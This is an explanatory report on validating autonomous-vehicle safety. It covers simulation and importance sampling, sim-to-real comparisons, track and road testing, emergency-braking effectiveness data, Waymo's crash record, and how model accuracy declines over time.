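To check generated images, the company can drive two cars side by side down the same street, use one car's recording to generate what the other should have seen, and run its pedestrian detector on both the generated and the real images. The important figure is how often the detector finds a person in only one of the two versions. A general score for image quality is a poor substitute, because a detector can react to details that people hardly notice and ignore others that look wrong to them.

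### Searching for failures and covering the scenarios

In an adversarial search, an algorithm changes a scenario step by step to make the car fail. It might start with a child who crosses 40 metres ahead, measure how close the car comes, and then change the child's starting point and speed until the car hits the child. This finds faults much faster than random testing. But if the search finds 50 crashes, the company still doesn't know whether they would happen once a week or once a century, and if it finds none, it may have missed the scenarios that cause them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only some of the possible failures.

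An unrestricted search also tends to find crashes that nobody could have avoided, such as hitting a child who appears two metres in front of the bumper. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations of dangerous situations for their unrealistic behaviour, motion and mix of scenarios. It uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers.

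Covering the range of possible situations requires a more systematic procedure. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a kind of driving test for automated cars. They describe a cut-in, for example, by the distance and speed difference between the two cars when the one cutting in starts to change lanes. For each combination, they calculate how hard the automated car must brake. They leave out combinations that need almost no braking or in which no car could stop in time, and sample the rest most densely where the risk is highest.

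*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* applied the test to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed on 6 of 14 driving skills. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing, it collided in 79% of runs. On unprotected left turns, it collided in only 7 of 273 runs, so it could easily have passed a test with only a handful of cases.

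The method gives a confidence level for a pass, but this relies on an assumption. If the car passes one case, it should very probably pass similar cases too. That is reasonable for braking distances and less so for software bugs. In a separate test with continuous traffic, the same researchers found that Autoware could get stuck in a roundabout when an entering vehicle encroached slightly. It happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so Autoware could have passed cases on either side of it. (Autoware's developers have since fixed the bug.)

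### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

Suppose a car crashes in one trip in a million, so p = 10⁻⁶. N simulated trips would produce Np crashes on average, and the relative standard error of the estimated crash rate would be about 1/√(Np). Reducing that error to 10% requires Np = 100, or 100 million trips. Liu and colleagues needed 936 hours on several cloud servers to simulate about 3,500 laps of a test route. At that speed, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

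Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. The company runs n trips, with situations drawn from q, and calculates

estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if trip i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The ratio p/q is the weight of the trip. The estimate is correct on average because q cancels out:

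Σ q(x) · I(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ I(x) · p(x)

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one trip in 100,000, the car crashes in 10% of these trips, and it never crashes otherwise. The company sets the simulator to produce such a cut-in on half of all trips. Each crash is weighted by the real cut-in rate divided by the simulated one, which is 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 1,900 trips the company sees about 95 crashes, so it estimates the crash rate as 95 × 0.00002/1,900, or one per million trips. The relative error is about 10%. Without the extra cut-ins, the company would need about 100 million simulated trips to get the same error.

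The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. An ordinary trip in this example has a weight of about 2, so a single unexpected crash on such a trip would raise the estimate from one in a million to about one in a thousand. That would at least warn the company that it had made the wrong situations frequent. The company would get no such warning about a dangerous situation that the simulator can't produce.

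Feng, Sun and colleagues made the approach practical for long drives in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They wanted the surrounding cars to learn when a dangerous manoeuvre would challenge the car under test, but the few useful moments in each drive were lost among the many uneventful ones. They therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reported that tests became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) treats dense reinforcement learning as established earlier work.

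Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, use a related method. At each moment, the simulator scores every possible action of each nearby vehicle by multiplying how likely the action is by how likely it is to cause a crash. It then makes the dangerous actions of the highest-scoring vehicle more frequent. The weight is a product over every time step of the trip, but the other vehicles behave normally, so their p and q are equal and drop out. The crash probabilities come from a model of a human driver, so the simulator concentrates on situations that are dangerous for human drivers. It may take much longer to find a situation that only software handles badly.

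Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier study that used the same simulation platform, found 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or about 2,000 times the human rate. More than half of the apparent improvement relative to human drivers comes from the human baseline, which rose from 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier study to 3.00 in the later one.

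### When the traffic model is wrong

The company never knows the real p(x). It uses the frequency in its traffic model, and importance sampling can't correct an error there.

Suppose the traffic model puts dangerous cut-ins at one trip in 500,000 when the true figure is one in 100,000. Each simulated crash then has a weight of 0.000002/0.5 = 0.000004, and the estimated crash rate is 0.2 in a million instead of 1. More generally, if the model gives every situation in a scenario S a fifth of its true probability, the scenario's contribution to the crash rate becomes

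Σ I(x) · p(x)/5, summed over all x in S

Neither n nor q appears in this sum, so running more trips narrows the error bars but leaves S's contribution at a fifth of its true value. If S causes 60% of all crashes and the model is right about everything else, the estimated total is 52% of the true total.

The error can be far larger than fivefold. In Chen and colleagues' data, deviations beyond five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as frequent as a normal distribution would predict.

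Liu and colleagues try to avoid this by building human error into their traffic model. Simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice one of their six nearest neighbours. They took the shares of different errors from studies of crash causes (for example, 41% for recognition errors and 33% for decision errors), then adjusted the error probabilities until the simulated mix of crash types resembled the real one. Human drivers in the finished model crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.

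The match is very close, but it mainly shows that the tuning worked, because the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights. The model would be more convincing if it also predicted something the tuning hadn't used, such as the number of near misses or the crash rate in another city.

A company can at least check how much its result depends on each assumed frequency. If it has stored every simulated trip, it can recalculate the weights with cut-ins twice or five times as common, without rerunning the simulations. If the crash rate then exceeds the limit, the frequency of cut-ins belongs in the assumption register, and somebody should measure it on the road.

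### Comparing virtual and physical runs

The most direct check on a simulator is to run the same scenarios virtually and physically. The simulator gives false confidence if the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm in the reverse case. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the sim-to-real gap. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Most of this research therefore doesn't show whether a simulator correctly predicts if a car would pass in reality.

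*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares real and simulated driving using a small model car. The car drove around obstacles on indoor tracks with one of two driving systems. One was a single network that steered from camera images, and the other had separate modules and detected obstacles by lidar. The researchers repeated the runs in three other setups: a simulator, the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, where they inserted virtual objects into the real car's sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

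| Track | Driving system | Real | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Lidar modules | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Lidar modules | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | Camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
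| New room | Lidar modules | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator was misleading in three of the six rows, with one false alarm and two cases of false confidence. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row. All the methods agreed on the easy track because nothing went wrong there, which shows how a badly chosen comparison can make a simulator look more accurate than it is.

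To find out why the lidar system failed on the hard track, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then succeeded, so the fault lay in perception, which the simulator had made too easy. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception failures. They did the same when they tested a real car running Autoware on a track among virtual traffic.

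Comparing paths as well as pass-or-fail results gives more information, but the two can disagree about which simulation is closer to reality. On the hard track, the lidar system's path with simulated sensors was on average 1.49 metres from the real one, slightly worse than the pure simulator's 1.37, but its failure count was closer to the real one. However, the car with simulated sensors hit a different obstacle from the one it hit in reality. A company should therefore record where and how each run fails, and count a match only if these agree too.

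The simulator also got the car's motion wrong. For the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one. Its turning circle was 45% too tight on left turns but only 14% too tight on right turns, probably because somebody had calibrated the simulator on right turns. The experiment used a toy car and few runs, so these percentages won't carry over to full-size vehicles. But it does show that a simulator can overestimate one quantity while underestimating another, and that adding a safety margin to its results is not enough.

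For a full-size car, the company could choose scenarios that the car only just passes or fails, and run each one both in the simulator and on a track. If the car passes 60 scenarios in the simulator and the same 60 on the track, then by the 3/N rule, probably fewer than 5% of simulator passes in similar scenarios are false. The company would have to repeat at least part of the comparison after changing the sensors, the driving software or the simulator.

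An imperfect simulator can also make a small number of real tests more informative. *Sim2Val* combines them in what statisticians call a control variate:

estimate = F − β · (G₁ − G₂)

F is the average result of the real runs, for example the distance to the nearest road user. G₁ is the average result when the simulator reruns those events, G₂ is the average simulated result over a much larger set of similar events, and β is a constant chosen to reduce the error. If the simulator always puts other cars half a metre too far away, that offset is in both G₁ and G₂ and cancels out. If real and simulated results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate falls at best to 1 − ρ² of its original value. In one of the paper's benchmark tests, ρ² was 0.57 at intersections, which is equivalent to having about 2.3 times as much real data. The method helps little with crashes, because a handful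 of real runs will normally contain none.

### Other simulators and regulators' criteria

Physical runs are expensive, so developers sometimes compare simulators with one another instead. If the simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong, but agreement proves much less because they can share a wrong assumption. For example, two simulators that both use normally distributed driver errors would agree that human drivers almost never crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise conclude that the reported benefits of combining simulators don't show that simulated results match physical ones.

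UNECE, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle regulations, has published criteria for simulators in the guidelines for its New Assessment/Test Method. They cover five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces measured data
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need
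- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the operational design domain and the system under test

The last criterion is probably the most useful because it ties a simulator to a particular claim. For example, the model-car simulator would have been adequate for testing a planner with known obstacle positions but useless for testing the camera network. The criteria don't specify how large an error is acceptable. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for researchers to establish limits by experiment for each kind of claim. Until those exist, a manufacturer and its regulator have to agree on limits case by case.

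### Traffic signals trained in simulation

Traffic-light controllers based on reinforcement learning raise the same problem on a larger scale. They learn which signal changes reduce waiting by trying out millions of them. No city would allow that on its streets, so developers train the controllers in a simulator.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Traffic Systems (ITS)*, a white paper from a 2021 meeting of experts, describes how AI could run a city's traffic lights. Cameras at each junction count and track vehicles, a program forecasts traffic, and an optimiser sends new signal plans to the junctions. A conventional controller at each junction still prevents conflicting green lights, but the AI can cause congestion, which the paper links to more accidents.

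Small errors in how a simulator models drivers can have large effects. In an invented example, a main road gets 40 seconds of green in every 90-second cycle, and 700 cars an hour arrive in one lane, or 17.5 per cycle. In the simulator, drivers lose two seconds when the light changes and then cross the line every two seconds, so 19 cars can get through and the queue clears. On the real street, drivers lose three seconds and cross every 2.2 seconds, a gap 10% longer than in the simulator, so only 16.8 cars get through per cycle and the queue grows by about 27 cars an hour. Fraunhofer IKS describes traffic more generally as having tipping points, where small changes in behaviour or minor roadworks cause a rapid change of state.

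A learned controller can respond to the growing queue by extending the green phase, but its estimate of the effect of each extra second also comes from the simulator. It may therefore take too little or too much time from the side road.

The simplest way to reduce the loss is to measure how quickly local drivers move off and put those values into the simulator. Developers can also vary the simulated drivers and the demand during training, a method called domain randomisation, so that the controller doesn't depend on one set of values. This protects only against variation within the chosen range, and the controller may do slightly worse in ordinary traffic. In grounded action transformation, a method from robotics, developers use some real data to learn how the street responds to each signal change. They then alter the controller's actions in the simulator so that the simulated traffic responds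 as the street does. In meta-learning, they train a controller on many traffic situations so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

It's hard to say which correction works best because, as Fraunhofer IKS points out, studies use different performance measures, artificial scenarios and different traffic simulators, so their results are difficult to compare. Researchers also often test a controller in a second simulator instead of on real streets. That shows whether the controller can cope with unfamiliar driver behaviour, but the second simulator also needs checking against real traffic. A city could do this cheaply before it hands over any lights, by letting the controller propose signal plans while the old system keeps running the lights. It could then compare the queues the simulator predicts under the old plans with the queues its cameras count.

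## Testing on tracks and public roads

A system in silent running works on live data but controls nothing, such as a signal controller that proposes plans while the old system keeps running the lights. Developers of automated cars usually start on a test track, then use silent running in a car that a person drives. Next come supervised driving with a person ready to take over, a limited driverless service, and expansion to more cars and cities. The public takes on more risk at each stage, so a company needs evidence from one stage before it starts the next. The table applies this to the company with the pedestrian monitor, and the conditions in its last column are invented.

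| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | Braking distances, reaction times, behaviour in staged near-collisions | Anything nobody thought to stage | Track and simulator agree in 60 borderline scenarios |
| Silent running | False alarms, and people the driver saw but the software didn't | How others react to the software's driving | At most one false alarm in ten hours |
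| Supervised driving | Other people's reactions, awkward or illegal manoeuvres | What would have happened if the supervisor had not taken over | Reruns of every takeover in simulation show a tolerable crash rate |
| Limited driverless service | Stranded cars, remote operators' workload, passengers' behaviour | Rare crashes, conditions elsewhere | Fewer injury crashes per kilometre than local drivers have |
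| Expansion | New road layouts, weather and habits | How the next software version will drive | The same checks again in each new city |

Governments add their own conditions. California, for example, issues separate permits for supervised testing, driverless testing and public deployment. Staged tests let developers repeat a rare encounter as often as they like, as in a four-hour test with school buses in Austin.

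Silent running is a good way to count the monitor's false alarms. Suppose employees drive the company's cars for 2,000 hours and the monitor gives 150 false alarms, or one every 13 hours. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between one every 11 hours and one every 16, which meets the claim of at most one every ten hours. The same drives provide little evidence of how often the monitor catches pedestrians the detector misses. At 30 km/h the cars cover 60,000 km, and the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path only about once every 10,000 km. Six misses are too few to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 70%, and the company would need to drive about a million kilometres to collect 100.

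Finding those misses also takes human review. When the driver brakes for a person the detector missed, the software can log the disagreement, but drivers also brake for potholes and missed turnings, so someone has to check each case. Silent running has the same weakness as replay. The driver decides where the car goes, so other road users can't react to what the planner would have done.

In supervised driving, other road users do react to the car, but good supervisors take over before a crash can happen. The company then has to simulate the next few seconds to estimate whether the car would have crashed, and any error in its simulated drivers affects the result. Supervision also gets harder as the software improves, because a person who has had nothing to do for three hours is slower to notice a mistake.

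### Emergency braking on the track

Millions of cars have automatic emergency braking, so researchers can compare track results with crashes on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, normally tests pedestrian braking with a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the clothes. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the track in black, white, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, arranged like those on road workers' clothing. The crossing was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

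The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows how much these two cars slowed on average with low beams on.

| Car | Light on the crossing | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
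| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for the reflective strips that road workers wear to be visible to drivers. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's ordinary night-time test, so a good result with one set of clothes did not carry over to another. How easily people can see the clothes did not predict the results either. On a lit crossing, the CR-V did far better with white clothes than with a reflective jacket, but it slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10 lux. The CX-5 did better with the jacket than with white clothes in all three lighting conditions. IIHS doesn't know why the strips caused trouble, but David Kidd, who wrote the study, suspects that their movement confused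 the sensors.

This is strong evidence of a fault in two cars. Researchers need crash records to find out how many people the fault injures, because that depends on how often someone wearing reflective strips steps in front of one of these cars at night.

### Emergency braking on the road

The largest set of records comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data for the non-profit MITRE to analyse. For the PARTS report *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine manufacturers supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles, and MITRE linked these lists to police-reported crashes in 16 states.

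Nobody knows how far each of those vehicles drove. MITRE therefore used cars that somebody else had hit from behind as a measure of how much each group was on the road, since emergency braking shouldn't prevent that kind of crash:

| | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 |
| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 |

Equipped cars hit someone 0.316 times for every time they were hit, a ratio 58% lower than the 0.756 for unequipped cars. Equipped cars are also newer and have different drivers. After adjusting statistically for such differences, PARTS estimates the reduction at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

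The method could slightly overstate the benefit of emergency braking. If sudden braking made equipped cars 5% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction would be about 46%. The study also counts every car built with the feature, including those whose drivers had switched it off, which understates the benefit.

The system prevented 46% of rear-end crashes for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023. The improvement is statistically significant, but the estimate for the newest cars assumes that the general safety trend of older model years continued. MITRE needed this assumption to separate the effect of braking from the effect of a newer car, because few cars built since 2020 lack the system.

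In the road data, emergency braking prevented a smaller share of crashes in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and at intersections, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry. Some conditions overlap, such as rain and wet roads, so the study can't isolate the effect of each. A track test with a car-shaped target in dry daylight would not cover any of these conditions.

Track results still had some value, because car models that failed the braking tests in NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program prevented fewer crashes on the road. But models with no recorded test result had a higher estimated effectiveness than the average.

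Pedestrian braking appears much less effective. PARTS found 9% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, with an interval of 3% to 14%. The reduction was 26% before adjustment, so the final figure depends heavily on getting the adjustment right. Earlier IIHS research found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but almost no effect on dark roads. PARTS found no difference between light and dark, but acknowledges that its sample of 4,168 such crashes among equipped cars may have been too small to detect one.

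The Forester can have a near-perfect track score and a 9% crash reduction on the road because the track score measures how well the system handles a situation it was built for, while the crash reduction also depends on how many crashes are of that kind. In the track test, a dummy crosses at a right angle in front of a car doing 25 mph. On public roads, some people are hit at 45 mph, or step out from behind a van too late for any brake to help.

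### How many miles are enough

The 3/N rule from the earlier sections follows from a short calculation. If a car has a probability F of a given event in each mile, the chance of no event in n miles is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

The 95% upper limit on F is the value at which the chance of recording no events is 5%. Setting e^(−Fn) = 0.05 gives F = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and

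n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. If the fleet's death rate matched that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

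Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show before release that a car causes few deaths. Showing that it causes few injuries takes much less driving. About 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car stays within a benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure, but that does not prove a lower death rate. The death rate of 1.09 covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo compares itself only with passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately. RAND's calculation also assumes that the same system drove all the miles.

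### Miles per software release

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire. The table shows how many miles each software release would accumulate at that rate before being replaced, for different assumed intervals between releases.

| Time between releases | Miles per release | Deaths expected at the human rate | Upper limit per 100 million miles if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
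| 2 weeks | 8 million | 0.09 | 37 |
| 6 weeks | 24 million | 0.26 | 12.5 |
| 13 weeks | 52 million | 0.57 | 5.8 |
| 52 weeks | 208 million | 2.27 | 1.4 |

If new software is released every six weeks, a record with no deaths would still be compatible with a death rate 11 times the human one. Even if the software stayed unchanged for a year, it would not reach RAND's 275 million miles.

Other outcomes need less driving to test. Waymo's benchmark for local drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If a release has no such crashes in 24 million miles, or six weeks of driving, the upper limit on its crash rate is about 0.12, which is enough to show that it beats the benchmark. With one such crash, the limit is 0.20, still just below the benchmark.

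It is harder to tell whether a software release is worse than the one before. At Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release in use for six weeks would have about 16 such crashes. A release that was 30% worse would have about 21, but one that was no worse would also have 21 or more about one time in seven. By the time the difference was clear, the company would probably have replaced the software.

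Developers can reasonably argue that older miles still count for something, since a release seldom changes everything, but this helps less than one might hope. If each release's miles count half as much as the next release's, the weighted total for a fleet on a six-week release cycle can never exceed 48 million, however long the fleet has been driving.

Waymo pools all its software releases in its published crash rates, and points out that researchers do the same for emergency braking, where PARTS combines data from several manufacturers. Waymo approves each new release through tests and a safety case, then uses the crash record as a later check on that process. On this view, a good record supports the approval process and is only indirect evidence for the current software.

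Small companies can still test some claims quickly. The company with the pedestrian monitor needs 300,000 km of driving to test its limit on unflagged misses. If it had 200 cars that each drove ten hours a day at 30 km/h, it would cover that distance in five days. That would be enough, provided reviewers found no unflagged miss and would have noticed one.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties. It excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied this method to 56.7 million miles of driving in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human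 benchmarks* (2025).

Up to June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. It counted about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, a reduction of 95%. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Recent serious crashes may also be missing from the count, because Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks each case as unknown until it has the report.

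The injury benchmark includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction to 74%, but the conclusion would still hold.

These results come from Waymo's own staff and data, so outside checks are important. The most thorough comes from IIHS. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that operators of automated cars reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed about a quarter, for example because a person was driving or the car had only run over some debris. They then read the descriptions of the remaining incidents, and at least two of the three agreed in only 22% of cases that a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police.

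This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The judgements are subjective, but small errors would not change the result. At the human rate there would have been about 200 crashes, so the researchers would have had to overlook more than 130 for the two rates to be equal.

They also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. On average, the software did not provoke more rear-end crashes by stopping suddenly, although cautious software might have been expected to. This is somewhat reassuring about emergency stops, but it doesn't show what would happen with a monitor that raised many more false alarms.

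Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo's published mileage and its descriptions of its crashes. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage and its competitors publish very limited figures or none. Only a very large error in the mileage would bring Waymo's injury-crash rate up to the benchmark, since the company would need to have driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports.

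Insurance claims don't depend on company crash reports, because the other party usually makes the claim. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Property-damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers, and bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent. Compared only with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the average human-driven car explains little of the difference.

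*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage data. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA. The mix can't show which cars crash more often, but it is consistent with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections and crashes with no other vehicle fell the most.

### Evidence from different cities

The next table shows Waymo's figures for injury crashes alongside IIHS results for all crashes that people would normally report. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the IIHS results by city.

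| Area | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Local drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Difference (Waymo, to June 2026) | Difference (IIHS, to December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
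| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not included |

The third column is the best evidence that the cars cope with new places. Local drivers' injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86. Austin and Atlanta, which Waymo entered later, fit the pattern. The overall reduction has also been stable, at 80% after 7.1 million miles in three cities and 82% after 271.3 million in five.

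The two comparisons give very different results for San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction among the first three cities and IIHS the smallest. They count different crashes over different periods, and Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may distort the IIHS figure. If the police record few minor crashes there, human drivers look safer than they are. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers in the whole urban area, without adjusting for dense districts as Waymo did. Both effects would make Waymo look worse than it is, but it's unclear whether they explain the whole difference.

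Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 50% higher in Los Angeles than in Phoenix, a difference that the average for all cities doesn't show. With roughly 58 crashes in one city and 52 in the other, chance alone would seldom produce such a gap. Human drivers' rate is only 28% higher in Los Angeles, so the city's harder traffic may not fully explain the gap.

Waymo chose all five areas, and none has appreciable snow. It also tests with supervisors on board, and 25 of its 89 reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened during supervised driving. The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo can prepare its cars for another warm American city and then drive there with few injuries on surface streets. A robotaxi company needs this kind of generalisation, but the record doesn't show how the system would perform in a held-out city, where it would arrive without preparation.

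Crash data are almost useless for judging safety in the first months in a city, when unfamiliar conditions should matter most. Waymo drove 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023. At the local human rates in the table, human drivers would have had about 0.5 and 0.3 injury crashes over those distances, so even a record with no crashes would not have shown whether Waymo's cars were safer. The IIHS result for Austin, 4% above the human rate, also comes from a small sample in the first year there, so the cars could be much safer or much less safe than local drivers.

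Waymo's mileage has grown so fast that the pooled record is fairly recent. The total was about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 and 170.7 million at the end of 2025, and 37% of the present total comes from the first half of 2026. Subtracting the March figures that EVwire reports from the June ones gives a rough estimate for the latest quarter of about 28 injury crashes in 51 million miles, or 0.55 per million, compared with about 0.70 before. The published percentages are rounded and Waymo may have revised older cases, so this doesn't establish that safety improved, but it shows no sign that safety got worse.

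Cars with a good average safety record can still mishandle a hazard they meet in a new city. In spring 2026, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio during severe weather. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported that the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent repair. San Antonio isn't one of the five areas in the crash comparison, and a car that enters a flood without a collision or injury wouldn't raise the injury-crash rate. Before entering a city, a company should list the local hazards its cars have rarely met, such as flash floods, and recreate them on a test track.

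## Measuring how accuracy declines as traffic changes

The pedestrian monitor's claim expires on 30 June 2027, but the company has no particular reason for that date yet. To choose a date well, the developers need to know how quickly the monitor's accuracy declines. They can estimate this before release by developing a version of the monitor using only older recordings and testing it on later ones.

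### Training on the past and testing on the future

Suppose a developer has five years of traffic data. She trains a model on the first 12 months and tests it on each of the following 24. Then she moves both periods forward by a month and trains and tests a new model. Sixty months allow 25 starting dates. Averaging the results by the model's age gives a curve of error against time since training. Every model needs the same amount of training data, or the later ones may look better because they had more. The 25 runs also share most of their data, so they provide much less evidence than 25 independent experiments.

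Splitting the data at random into training and test sets hides the decline. If a city opens a new bridge in July and the developer splits the whole year's data this way, most of the days after the opening end up in the training set. The model learns the new traffic pattern and does well on the test days. A model trained in June and used in August would have had no data from after the opening to learn from.

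*Mind the Gap* (2021) measured this effect in language models, which have the same problem because news and vocabulary change. It compared models trained only on older text with control models trained on the same amount of text, chosen without regard to date. On the same test texts, the models trained only on older text did worse in every test period.

One later test period is not enough either. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that a result from a single period can't show whether performance deteriorates, because that takes measurements at several ages. The later period may also just be harder, for example because it snowed. As with a held-out city, a second model settles the question, in this case a fresh one trained on other data from the test period:

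ageing loss = error of the old model − error of the fresh model, both on the same test data

*Time Waits for No One!* (2021) makes this comparison for many pairs of periods, fits a straight line to the differences, and uses the line's slope as the rate of decline.

Accuracy can rise and fall with the seasons. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found a roughly linear decline from year to year, but models trained on one month of news also did relatively well on the same month in other years. A traffic model trained only in summer might likewise lose accuracy in January and recover by July. A developer who tested it only at 12 months would miss the winter drop.

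### The 91% figure

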